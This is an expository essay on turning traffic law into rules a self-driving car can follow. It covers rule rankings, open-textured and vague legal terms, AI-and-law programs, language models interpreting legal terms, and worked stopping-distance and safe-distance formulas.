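| Trajectory | Distance short of 1.5 m | Time over the line | Delay |
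|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.9 m | 0 s | 2 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 5 s | 4 s |
| Wait for the repair | 0 m | 0 s | 600 s |

The car rules out squeezing past because it is the only option that breaks the top rule. Crossing and waiting tie on that rule, so the car compares them on the second. It waits, because waiting involves no time over the line. The ten-minute delay doesn't count, because a strict ranking considers a lower rule only when the options tie on every higher one. If the designer swapped the second and third rules, the car would cross the line.

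Many planners use penalties instead. Suppose the car gets 1 penalty point for each second of delay, 20 for each second over the line, and 500 for each metre it is too close to a person. Crossing then adds up to 104 points, squeezing past to 452 and waiting to 600, so the car crosses, as most human drivers probably would. But if oncoming traffic makes crossing impossible, the car squeezes past the lorry driver to save ten minutes, which a strict ranking would rule out however long the delay.

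Censi and colleagues also let the designer leave some rules unranked. If the rules on the solid line and on delay have no order between them, the rulebook ranks neither crossing nor waiting above the other, because crossing is worse on the first rule and waiting is worse on the second. The result is again "undecided", and the car needs a tie-break. Manas and colleagues describe a later version that removes this gap by making every rule comparable with every other, which means someone must decide in advance how the rules compare.

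A rulebook also differs from defeasible logic in how it treats the losing rule. In defeasible logic, when the officer stops a car on the junction, Article 84 gives her instruction priority, so the driver has not broken Article 14. In a rulebook, the car breaks the lower-ranked rule by a measured amount to follow a higher one. This may make no difference to how the car steers, but it makes a large difference in court, where even a small breach is still a breach. Manas and Adrian Paschke have worked on a method that distinguishes violations from permitted exceptions. It has a base rule against crossing a solid line and a separate layer of exceptions, one of which permits crossing with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. The system can then log whether a manoeuvre was a violation or came under an exception.

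### Duties that begin with a breach

Sometimes the car has already broken a rule. For example, traffic ahead may stop suddenly and leave the car on a junction that Article 14 requires it to keep clear. The car should then get off the junction as soon as it safely can. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a term that goes back to a 1963 paper by Roderick Chisholm.

Such a duty resembles an exception, but a programmer who enters it as one gets the law wrong. If "a car on a junction must leave it" were an exception to Article 14, Article 14 would stop applying to any car blocking a junction, so blocking one would no longer be a breach. The original duty must stay in force, and count as breached, when the new one begins. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo extended defeasible logic for this purpose with chains of duties, such as a duty to keep the junction clear, failing that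 to leave it at once, and failing that to accept the penalty.

The RVV has no article on clearing a junction. The closest is Article 74, which forbids pedestrians to start crossing at a red light and requires those already crossing to walk on as quickly as possible. Other duties do apply after something has gone wrong. Article 43 forbids drivers to stop on the carriageway of a motorway. Under Article 58, as enacted in 1990, a stationary vehicle that approaching drivers may not notice in time needs a warning triangle about 30 metres away. A car with nobody in it cannot put out a triangle, but the article exempts vehicles with their hazard lights flashing. After an accident, Article 7 WVW forbids those involved to leave until others have had the chance to identify them and it is clear that nobody at the scene still needs treatment.

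A car can get stuck here if its designer treats the rules as absolute limits. Manas and colleagues describe planning systems in which a monitor rejects any plan that breaks a formal rule. If the car is already standing on the junction, every plan begins with a breach of Article 14, even the plan to drive off, so the monitor must either reject them all or leave the choice to a back-up system.

A rulebook handles this better because it measures how badly a rule is broken. If it measures a breach of Article 14 by the time spent on the junction, leaving after three seconds is better than leaving after thirty, so the car clears the junction without a separate rule. This works only where the new duty is to break the old one less. Staying at the scene of an accident does not make the collision any milder. If the rulebook scores only how hard the car hits something, driving away afterwards does not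 worsen the score, and it also avoids delay. The designer has to add the duty to stay as a separate rule that takes effect after an accident.

### Who may set the ranking?

In the lorry example, the order of two rules determines whether the car crosses a solid line or blocks a lane for ten minutes, and Dutch law does not clearly settle that order. Article 5 WVW, which is higher law, forbids impeding traffic. It would favour crossing, but only if waiting behind a broken-down lorry counts as impeding. An engineer who ranks one rule above the other is therefore making the kind of decision that the legislature made in Article 84 and the Supreme Court made for Article 54.

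Human drivers also make such decisions, but each driver decides a single case, in circumstances she can see, and can be held accountable for that decision. A rulebook fixes the decision in advance for every car that runs it, including on roads its designer has never seen.

The RVV carefully limits the power to depart from its rules. Under Article 87 of the 1990 decree, the road authorities may exempt people from listed provisions, such as the duty to keep right and the ban on crossing solid lines, but not from the rules on blocking junctions, priority from the right or special manoeuvres. Article 91 lets the drivers of emergency vehicles depart from the RVV, but only as far as their task requires. A manufacturer that ranks Article 14, the ban on blocking junctions, below passenger comfort would be granting its own cars an exemption that a road authority could not give them.

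Censi and colleagues rank some ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and local driving customs below it. Manas and colleagues note that if a car using this ranking breaks a traffic rule, it can later identify the higher rule it was obeying. This explanation is useful to investigators, but it becomes a legal defence only if the law also recognises the higher rule, as Dutch law does with necessity. According to the survey, a court or regulator will have the last word, and the industry may push for a somewhat flexible legal standard of the "reasonable" automated vehicle.

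Prakken suggests that government and industry, possibly with insurers, develop joint standards for how automated cars should behave. He proposes this for vague legal terms, but the standards could also rank conflicting rules. They would carry more weight than one company's choice, although a court could still reject them. Amending the law would be better, and the Dutch legislature has already added priority rules in Articles 63a and 63b. But a legislature can only resolve conflicts that somebody has noticed, and those most likely to be missed arise in rare situations where several obscure rules apply. Software can search for conflicts before the car goes on the road, but as Manas and colleagues warn, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

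## Open-textured terms

A program can contain every rule of the RVV, with the right priorities, and still fail to interpret one of them correctly. Article 43 allows a car onto the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency. When a warning light comes on, the car has to determine whether that is an emergency. Priority rules don't help with this, and a definition of "emergency" would help less than one might expect.

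In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann wrote that he thought most words for things in the world have "open texture", meaning that their definitions do not settle every possible case. Suppose the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or died and came back to life. The meaning of "cat" does not settle whether it would still be one, because nobody has ever needed to decide. We could add a rule for giant cats, but something else could always happen that our rules do not cover.

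H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea to legislation. In his best-known example, from 1958, a rule forbids people to take vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) recounts Hart's view that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt", and that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra. Hart did not attribute the doubt to bad drafting, since nobody can foresee everything people will bring to a park.

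Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in the same year that even the core depends on the purpose of the rule. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. (Heydari and Leowald list a war-memorial tank among Hart's own doubtful cases, but the memorial was Fuller's example, and it troubles Hart's theory because the word "vehicle" so clearly applies.) Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule is aimed at the second man, even though only the first is asleep.

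If Hart is right, a program that recognises vehicles perfectly can apply the rule to all the clear cases without knowing what the rule is for. The program will sometimes misapply the rule even in those cases if Fuller is right. The memorial truck is then an unforeseen exception, like Elmer Palmer's inheritance, and getting better at recognising trucks would not help the program handle it.

### Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity

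An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) give the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning without a sharp boundary. A drafter can remove an ambiguity by stating which meaning applies, and can reduce vagueness by giving a number. Neither remedy removes open texture, because a new case may differ from earlier ones in a way the drafter did not foresee. A park authority that bans vehicles could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. This definition would allow bicycles, but it would also ban electric wheelchairs, and the authority would have to revisit it when someone invented a new means of transport.

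Dutch traffic law has fewer open-textured terms than most law. Prakken counts only three open provisions in the WVW: Article 5 on danger and obstruction, Article 6 on causing death or serious injury by one's own fault, and Article 185 on liability. The RVV adds a handful of terms, such as "emergency" and "unnecessary noise". The duty to keep right "as much as possible" is also open-textured. A car programmed to follow those words literally would drive with its wheels against the kerb. Prakken reads them as requiring what is reasonable in the traffic at that moment, which the car has to judge.

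Some open-textured terms are a problem for courts but not for designers of self-driving cars. Lawyers disagree about whether the "driver" of such a car is the person behind the wheel, the manufacturer or the car itself. Prakken points out that this matters when the car's behaviour has to be classified afterwards. A designer can make the car keep right whoever the driver is. The terms that remain difficult are those that affect what the car should do next, such as "emergency".

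Open wording may even help human drivers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that some legal "fog" keeps drivers attentive. Her evidence comes from "shared space" streets, where planners remove markings and signals so that drivers have to watch the people around them. Speeds and accidents can fall as a result. But an unclear rule does not make a program more attentive. Its designer would have to give it a way to detect when it is unsure, and then make it slow down.

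### Separating easy questions from hard ones

Anne Gardner built a program that could do this for legal questions as part of her doctoral research at Stanford, which she completed in 1984. The program analysed law school exam problems about whether two parties had made a contract. It represented a negotiation as a network of legal states, such as an open offer or an acceptance, and used rules of contract law to move between them.

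Gardner's program eventually reaches a rule containing a word that no further rule defines. Rissland, Ashley and Loui explain in *AI and Law*, a short history of the field, that the program then turns to examples, which are typical fact patterns rather than actual precedents. Suppose a buyer writes to ask whether a seller will supply a carload of salt at a certain price. The program applies commonsense rules to interpret the message and compares it with the stored examples. If everything it finds points the same way, it treats the question as easy and continues. If the examples conflict, or it finds nothing useful, it marks the question as hard and leaves it open.

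The program then works out what would follow from each answer and presents the results as a tree. If the buyer's message was an offer, the seller's reply may have completed the contract. If it was only an inquiry, the reply may itself be an offer, which the buyer is free to refuse. A lawyer can see from the tree which question needs an answer and how much depends on it.

Gardner's method can go wrong without warning, because it treats a question as hard only if the stored knowledge reveals a difficulty. Fuller's truck satisfies every ordinary test for a vehicle, so a program of this kind would classify the question as easy and ban the truck unless somebody had already entered an example about memorials. Gardner also chose favourable conditions, since legal scholars had already restated American contract law as a set of rules and she entered the facts of each problem by hand.

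### Arguing from precedents

Rissland and Ashley's HYPO and its successor CATO used real precedents. Vincent Aleven designed CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. It describes each case by its factors, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. In a trade-secrets dispute, for example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if it took security measures and weaker if it told outsiders the secret. HYPO used an earlier version of factors, called "dimensions", which could also record degrees, such as how many outsiders knew.

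A group of old hunting cases illustrates the method on a small scale. These cases have become a standard test for programs of this kind (Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2022, *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law: The Second Decade*). In each case, one person was trying to catch an animal and another interfered, and the court had to decide whether the first person already had a legally protected right to the animal.

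| Case | Animal not yet caught (helps defendant) | Plaintiff earning a living (helps plaintiff) | Plaintiff on own land (helps plaintiff) | Defendant earning a living (helps defendant) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, 1805 | Yes | No | No | No | Defendant |
| Ducks, 1707 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Plaintiff |
| Pilchards (new case) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | ? |

In the new case, a fisherman has almost closed his net around a shoal of pilchards when a rival rows through the gap and takes them. A HYPO-style program looks for precedents that share factors with this case. It cites the duck case for the fisherman, because that plaintiff was also earning a living and had not yet caught the animals. For the rival, it distinguishes the duck case, because the duck catcher was on his own land and the neighbour who frightened the ducks away was not working for a living, and cites the fox case,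 in which the hunter lost because he had not yet caught the fox. It then distinguishes the fox case for the fisherman, because the fox hunter was out for sport.

The duck case is the closer precedent because it shares two factors with the new case, while the fox case shares only one of them. Even so, the English court that decided the pilchard case in 1844 held that the fish did not yet belong to the fisherman. HYPO and CATO would not have predicted which side would win. Sartor and colleagues explain that the systems produced arguments for both sides without trying to decide which were stronger.

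In 1993, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed a way to choose between the arguments. They attached a legal purpose to each factor, so that the program could compare purposes as well as facts. For example, a rule that hunters have no claim to uncaught animals promotes legal certainty, because otherwise everybody who lost a chase could sue. The method builds Fuller's point into the program, but somebody still has to decide whether certainty matters more than protecting people's livelihoods.

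The philosopher John Horty, developing a proposal by Grant Lamond, offers a different method that can give a verdict. It treats each precedent as a ranking of reasons. Heydari and Leowald apply it to Hart's park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach dangerous speeds, although people ride it for recreation. That decision ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must ban a motorised scooter that presents the same danger. It must admit a child's tricycle, because recreation is the only reason that applies. An ambulance is there to save lives, which is a reason no court has weighed, so the precedents allow the court to decide either way.

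Heydari and Leowald expect this free area to shrink as precedents accumulate, and it may if courts keep weighing familiar reasons in the same way. But Waismann argued that new cases bring new features, and a single new feature is enough to put a case back in the free area, where the ranking does not determine what a car should do.

### Learning the answers without the reasons

In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon tested whether a program could learn the reasons behind decisions from the decisions alone. He used neural networks, programs that adjust the strength of their internal connections until their outputs match a set of examples. Nobody could say for certain what the correct reasons were in real cases, so he invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital.

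The benefit had six conditions, including that the two people were married, that the couple's capital did not exceed a fixed amount, and that the claimant was of pensionable age (60 for women and 65 for men). A program generated the cases and decided them by these rules. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) on 2,400 cases and tested them on another 2,000. All three designs got about 99% of the decisions right.

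He then checked what the networks had learned about age. If a claimant met the other conditions, the networks with one and two hidden layers would pay the benefit at almost any age, even close to one year old. The network with three layers took age and sex into account, but it set the difference between the qualifying ages for men and women at 15 years instead of 5, and paid everybody over 40.

The network could score highly with the wrong rule because four of the six conditions were enough to explain about 99% of the cases. A claimant who was too young had usually failed another condition too, so a network could correctly reject the claim without using age. Bench-Capon then generated training cases with a more careful spread of met and unmet conditions. A network trained on these came closer to the real rule, but its age limits were 45 and 50.

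He could detect the error only because he had written the rules himself. In a real field of law, an accuracy of 99% would have looked like success. Dan Hunter objected in 1999 that the experiment showed little about law, because the cases came from fixed rules and contained none of the conflicts and changes of real case law. That limits what the 99% proves, but it also makes the networks' failure more worrying, since they missed a condition even though the rule was simple and every decision was consistent.

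### What language models do with legal terms

A language model learns much about how people use words like "vehicle" and "emergency" from the large amounts of text it is trained on. It can also read judgments directly, so researchers don't have to enter factors by hand. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ATRIE, a system that reads Chinese court decisions and writes an explanation of a vague legal term.

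One of the terms is "dwelling", because Chinese law punishes theft from a dwelling more severely than ordinary theft. The system searches a database of judgments for those that cite the relevant article and use the term in the section where the court gives its reasons. A language model picks out the judgments that discuss the term in detail and extracts the reasons. Cases in which the term applied outnumbered the others by more than ten to one, so the system keeps only a sample of the cases in which it applied. The model then writes an explanation with an analysis, examples of when the term does and does not apply, and guidance on borderline cases. For 16 terms, it drew on 2,642 cases, or about 165 per term.

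To test the explanations, Luo and colleagues gave a model the facts of other cases and had it decide whether the term applied. In one case, a man visited a prostitute at her house and then stole from her. The court held that the house was not a dwelling for this purpose, because it served as a place of business rather than a family home. The model classified the house as a dwelling when given no explanation, but with ATRIE's explanation it reached the court's conclusion for broadly the same reasons.

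| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.4% |
| Explanation by legal professionals | 72.1% |
| Explanation by a model without cases | 72.4% |
| ATRIE's explanation, based on cases | 75.0% |

The improvement is real but small, and the starting accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the term applied in about two-thirds of the test cases and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 67%. The cases were harder than average, since the courts had found the term worth discussing. The model, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Two legal experts marked the explanations out of ten. They preferred ATRIE's overall, mainly because those were more comprehensive and easier to read, but for accuracy they gave ATRIE's explanations 7.18 and the professionals' 7.68.

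Other researchers have tested whether a model's answer changes when the question is reworded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) does this with questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms and compares the answers with those of native speakers. It reports that the answers changed with the type of model, its size and the phrasing, and that some models matched human judgements only for some phrasings. Using the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer, instead of the answer itself, was no more reliable. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports somewhat better results for the most advanced models, which are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones and agree with people to some extent. But they can still give an implausible answer when they have to say yes or no, as a car must when deciding whether to use the hard shoulder.

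Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise an objection that better models would not remove, unlike the usual concern about reliability. Their example is *Snell*, an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT, which answered that it could, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubt that there is a single right answer, because "landscaping" may mean making land attractive, maintaining plants or altering the ground. A judge would compare these readings and defend one in public, where others could attack the reasoning, whereas the model gives one reading as if it were a fact about the language.

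Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which several models applied the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think agreement might have been worse, because it would have hidden that reasonable people differ.

This objection is strong for a judge, who can take the time to consider other readings, but weaker for a car, which has to settle on one reading whatever technology it uses. Designers can avoid making that choice silently if they find out which terms are in dispute, choose a reading of each in advance, and publish it.

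Disagreement itself can be used to find them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a group of raters whether a rule permits a particular case and whether it prohibits it, and combine the two answers into a score between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (permitted). If *m* is the average score across the raters, the disagreement about that case is:

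```
d = 4 × m × (1 − m)
```

If all the raters agree that the park rule prohibits a lorry, *m* is 0 and so is *d*. If 24 of 30 raters firmly believe that it permits a bicycle and the other six firmly believe that it prohibits one, *m* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.64. An even split gives *d* its maximum value of 1. The average of *d* over many cases measures how ambiguous the rule is for that group of people.

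Dong and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the raters, each with a different background and concerns. The simulated raters' disagreement correlated with that of real people in the one field where they compared the two. They also wrote some rules that sounded decisive but led to disputes, and others that sounded vague but did not. The simulated raters' answers distinguished the two kinds, whereas a model's direct ratings of each rule's ambiguity did not. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests a better way to do what Gardner's program attempted. A question would count as hard when readers answer it differently, even if no stored example reveals a difficulty.

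### Liability on Dutch roads

Prakken doubts that the argument programs can do much for a self-driving car. HYPO was meant to help an advocate prepare for an opponent, which a car on the road doesn't have. The car also needs a reliable conclusion about how to drive, and he finds the Dutch case law too sparse and inconsistent to provide one. He thinks statistical learning from cases fails for the same reason, because it needs a known and stable set of factors and many decided cases with little inconsistency among them.

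Article 185 WVW, with its defence of force majeure, is a good test of this. The owner of the vehicle may have to compensate an injured pedestrian or cyclist even if the driver broke no traffic rule. The article contains no rules on how to drive, but an owner who wants to avoid paying needs a car that drives as the courts expect, and the courts explain what they expect in rulings on individual accidents.

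Dutch court decisions do contain factors of the kind CATO uses. If the victim is over fourteen, the victim's mistake amounts to force majeure only if it was so improbable that the driver could not reasonably be expected to allow for it. If the victim is younger, the mistake must come close to deliberate recklessness. Dutch commentators suggest the example of older children who dare each other to run across the road just in front of traffic. A small child's carelessness in running into the road does not qualify. Drivers must take extra care near bus stops, pedestrian crossings, cycle paths and obstacles, and a force majeure defence practically never succeeds if the driver saw the victim or should have done. Local habits also count, and one court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam.

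A programmer could put these factors into a table like the one for the hunters and have the program argue for both the owner and the victim. This would rarely change the outcome, because the victim nearly always wins. Prakken's description of the case law as inconclusive therefore fits the courts' reasons, which vary from case to case, better than the outcomes. He relies on a commentary from 2016, so later decisions could have changed the details.

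Because the outcomes are so lopsided, a car can follow a simple policy without comparing precedents as it drives. It should plan as if any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist will count against its owner. Prakken similarly concludes that the car must take every reasonable measure to avoid such collisions, and that courts very seldom find a measure unreasonable.

However, the policy does not specify how slowly the car should pass a bus stop, and more judgments of the same kind would not help much. Drivers who pass a bus stop at 40 km/h without hitting anybody do not appear in the case law, and a court that holds a driver liable for a collision need not say what speed would have been slow enough. If the car crawls past every stop to be safe, it may impede traffic and break Article 5.

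A program that learned from these cases could also repeat the error of Bench-Capon's networks. Suppose force majeure succeeded in one case out of fifty. A program that always predicted "liable" would be right 98% of the time without having learned anything about bus stops, children or unlit bicycles.

Prakken's point about the missing opponent seems weaker. Horty's account needs no opponent to reach a conclusion from the same kind of precedents that HYPO uses. A program can also check its own plan by generating arguments against it. After an accident there will be an opponent, because the victim's lawyer will ask why the car did not slow down. A manufacturer could use a program like HYPO during design to anticipate what that lawyer might say. This is compatible with Prakken's view, since he accepts that past cases can supply situations for testing a car.

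Language models make that use easier. A system like ATRIE could list the circumstances mentioned in the Dutch judgments, and engineers could turn the list into tests with unlit cyclists and children stepping out from behind a bus. But Luo and colleagues say their method needs enough published cases, and they found that explanations improved as the number of cases grew. They could balance their sample because there were enough decisions with the rarer outcome. If Dutch courts almost never accept force majeure, there are few judgments from which a language model could extract reasons for accepting it.

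A model would also be of little use for deciding such questions on the road. An accuracy of 75% on hard cases may be good enough for a first draft that a lawyer will check, but not for a decision that the car carries out immediately. Better models will presumably be more accurate, but they will not make the courts' reasons more consistent. Prakken's verdict therefore still holds for a car that reasons from case law while driving, though it is too pessimistic about what the same cases can contribute to the car's design.

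### Who answers the hard questions?

Gardner's program could leave a question open because a lawyer would read its output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for online content rules. A model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same rule, and if the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who write the rules. Luo and colleagues likewise leave the final decision to a judge.

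Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a court has to give judgment even if the law is unclear or has a gap. A self-driving car also has to act when the law is unclear, but it has seconds instead of months, hears no argument and has no authority to settle the law for anybody else.

Suppose the car with the warning light correctly marks "Is this an emergency?" as a hard question. It could ask its passenger, who may be asleep, or a remote operator, who needs time to understand the situation. In the meantime it has to keep driving with the fault or stop. If it stops in its lane, it breaks the ban on stopping on a motorway carriageway. If it stops on the hard shoulder, which is reserved for emergencies, it has already treated the fault as one. Flagging the question helps on a quiet street, where the car can pull over and wait for advice, but on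 a motorway it mostly produces a record of the car's uncertainty.

It is better to ask before the car is on the road. Designers could test the rules on thousands of imagined situations, collect those on which readers disagree, and ask lawyers and the road authorities to resolve them. The joint standards that Prakken proposes could include the answers as concrete tests. These tests need not capture the full legal meaning of a term, as long as a car that passes them complies with it. The authorities could then decide which faults count as an emergency, and the car would only have to detect them. For a fault that nobody thought to include, the car would use a default chosen by its designers.

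## Vague terms and numerical thresholds

The authorities can list the faults that count as an emergency because faults come in kinds, whereas distances and speeds vary continuously. The RVV, for example, bans full-beam headlights "at a short distance" behind another vehicle. Twenty metres is certainly short and two kilometres certainly isn't, but no particular metre marks the boundary. In borderline cases, a person who knows the exact distance and understands the word perfectly well may still be unable to decide whether it is short, so better sensors would not help.

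The ancient paradox of the heap shows why vague terms are awkward for a program. If 20 metres is a short distance, adding one centimetre surely doesn't change that. A program that accepts this principle and applies it 198,000 times concludes that two kilometres is short. A numerical threshold would prevent this, but a legislature that omits one usually has a reason.

### Why legislators leave out the number

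The distance at which full beam dazzles the driver ahead depends on the bends, the slope and the weather, so any single figure would be too strict on some roads and too lax on others. In 1992 the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of precise and vague rules. A precise rule costs more to write because somebody has to find the right answer in advance, while a vague rule costs more to apply because somebody has to find the answer each time. The vague rule is therefore cheaper for situations that seldom arise. Self-driving cars remove much of this saving, since their designers have to work out an answer in advance anyway.

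A legal standard can also be too vague to enforce. From late 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on most highways, and drivers had to keep to a speed "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. In 1996 a patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph on a narrow, hilly road. The patrolman was sure this was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The Montana Supreme Court held in 1998 that the rule was too vague to be a basis for punishment, and the legislature restored a numerical limit the next year.

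Most traffic codes mix vague terms with numerical thresholds. Yu (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, counts 25 articles on driving motor vehicles in China's main traffic regulation. Eleven of them restrict speed and three restrict distance, some with a figure and others with a vague description.

*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) argues that numerical provisions in ordinary legal language easily have absurd mathematical consequences, and that writing the law in code would not reveal all of them. European rules on tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, once counted a whole minute as driving if the lorry moved at any point in it. A driver who crept forward for five seconds in every minute of an hour-long traffic jam therefore recorded a full hour of driving.

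Even a numerical threshold can be copied incorrectly. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) says that British law defined a moped by a top speed of 30 mph in 1977 and later changed this to 50 and then 45 mph. The later figures are almost certainly in kilometres per hour, since the present limit is 45 km/h, or about 28 mph. A program that read them as miles per hour would misclassify some motorcycles as mopeds.

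### Degrees of truth and fixed thresholds

One standard way to put a vague word into a program is fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true. It grew out of work that Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, published in 1965. A programmer might give "this distance is short" the value 1 up to 50 metres and 0 from 250 metres, with the value falling steadily in between, so that the statement is half true at 150 metres.

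Treating "short" as a matter of degree reflects how people use the word, but the headlights are either on full beam or not, so the programmer has to choose a value at which the car dips them. If she chooses 0.5, the car dips them at 150 metres, just as it would if she had entered 150 metres as the limit. Combining statements also gives odd results. In the usual version of fuzzy logic, "not short" has the value 1 minus the value of "short", and an "and" statement has the lower of the values of its two parts. At 150 metres, "the distance is short and it is not short" is therefore half true, although it is a contradiction. Degrees are more useful where the response can vary too, as when a car slows down slightly for an empty bus stop and much more for a crowded one.

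The other standard treatment is a fixed threshold, which is easy to test and gives a definite answer, but loses the gradual change that made the word vague. If the threshold is 150 metres, the car dips its lights at 149 but may dazzle a driver at 151, and if its measurements fluctuate by a few metres around the threshold, the lights will flicker. Engineers prevent the flicker with two thresholds, so that the car dips its lights at 150 metres and raises them again only beyond 180. A fixed number also doesn't account for the hills and the weather, which are why the law gives no number.

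The threshold needn't match the legal term exactly, though, as long as the car stays within the law. Prakken uses "operationalising" to mean replacing a vague term with a concrete test like this. It is easy for headlights, because a car that dips them whenever it detects a vehicle within 500 metres complies with any sensible reading of "a short distance". But the car sees less of the road with dipped headlights, and Article 19 RVV requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, so it may have to slow down. Being cautious is harder at a yellow light, because both stopping and driving on can be dangerous.

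### The yellow light

Under Article 68 RVV, a yellow light means stop, unless the car is already so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Suppose the light changes while a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop is:

```
d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

v = speed,  t = reaction time,  a = braking rate
```

The inputs are illustrative, with a reaction time of one second and a dry, level road. Braking at 3 m/s² is firm but comfortable, while braking at 6 m/s² would throw a bag off the seat.

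| Braking rate | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 14 m | 32 m | 46 m |
| 6 m/s² | 14 m | 16 m | 30 m |

If the light is 60 metres away, the car must stop whether its designer sets the limit of reasonable braking at 3 m/s² or 6 m/s². If the light is 20 metres away, the car may drive on under either limit. At 38 metres, the designer's choice decides what the law requires. A car with the 3 m/s² limit will drive on, and one with the 6 m/s² limit has to stop. Stopping from 38 metres takes about 4 m/s², which is physically possible, but whether it is *reasonable* depends on factors such as rain, passengers standing in a bus, or a lorry close behind.

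If the car reacts in 0.2 seconds, faster than a human driver, the two totals fall to about 35 and 19 metres. It can then stop comfortably from 40 metres, while a human driver braking equally gently cannot. Article 68 seems to require the car to stop, because stopping is reasonably possible for it. But the driver behind may expect it to go through, and may hit it.

A car that brakes only gently cannot always avoid running a red light. Suppose the yellow light lasts three seconds, during which the car covers just under 42 metres at a steady 50 km/h. If the light turns yellow when the car is 44 metres from the line, a car with a one-second reaction time that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² cannot stop in time. If it drives on, it reaches the line just under 0.2 seconds after the light turns red. Traffic engineers call the stretch of road where this happens the dilemma zone. According to *Inefficiently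 Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), American red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so the car might not get a ticket, but it would still have crossed on red. The designer can remove the problem by allowing harder braking, and the road authority can remove it by keeping the light yellow for longer, but each needs to know the other's number to choose a sensible one.

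### A proof about "safe distance"

The German road traffic regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, or StVO) contain a similar vague term. Drivers must generally keep far enough from the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. In 2017 Albert Rizaldi and colleagues, including the legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf, formalised this rule in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The group first wrote the traffic rules with terms such as "safe distance" left abstract, then replaced each term with a condition on positions, speeds and accelerations. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) lists the StVO's safe distance among the terms for which researchers have a machine-checked proof.

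*SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking the driving decisions of a language model, uses this formula for the rule:

```
d = v × t + v² / (2 × a) − w² / (2 × b)

v, a = speed and braking rate of the car behind
w, b = speed and braking rate of the car in front
t    = reaction time of the car behind
```

The first two terms are the stopping distance from the yellow-light example. The last is the distance the front car covers while braking, which gives the car behind extra room. If the gap is larger than *d*, the car behind is keeping a safe distance.

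The formula assumes that both cars travel in a straight line and brake at a constant rate until they stop, and that the car behind keeps its speed until it reacts. If the front car hits a wall instead of braking, it stops almost at once and the gap will be too short. The formula also requires the front car's braking rate, which a camera cannot measure.

The same year, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a model called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Its formula also allows for the car behind speeding up before it reacts. With both cars at 100 km/h and a reaction time of one second, the required gap varies a good deal:

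| Test | Required gap |
|---|---|
| StVO formula, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 28 m |
| StVO formula, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and front car at 8 m/s² | 44 m |
| RSS with the same braking rates, rear car first speeds up at 2 m/s² | 54 m |
| German rule of thumb: half the speedometer reading, in metres | 50 m |

A proof can establish that the rear car will not hit the front one if the gap is large enough and the assumptions hold, but not that a German court would assume a deceleration of 6 m/s² rather than 8 m/s².

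The proof is still useful, because the simple formula is not always right. It compares only the places where the two vehicles would stop, and they may collide before that. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h, which can brake at 8 m/s², is behind a badly loaded lorry travelling at 72 km/h, which can brake at only 3 m/s². With a reaction time of one second, the formula requires a gap of about 20 metres. But the car gains more than 28 metres on the lorry before it has slowed to the lorry's speed, so with a gap of 20 metres it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. A proof has to cover such cases separately or exclude them.

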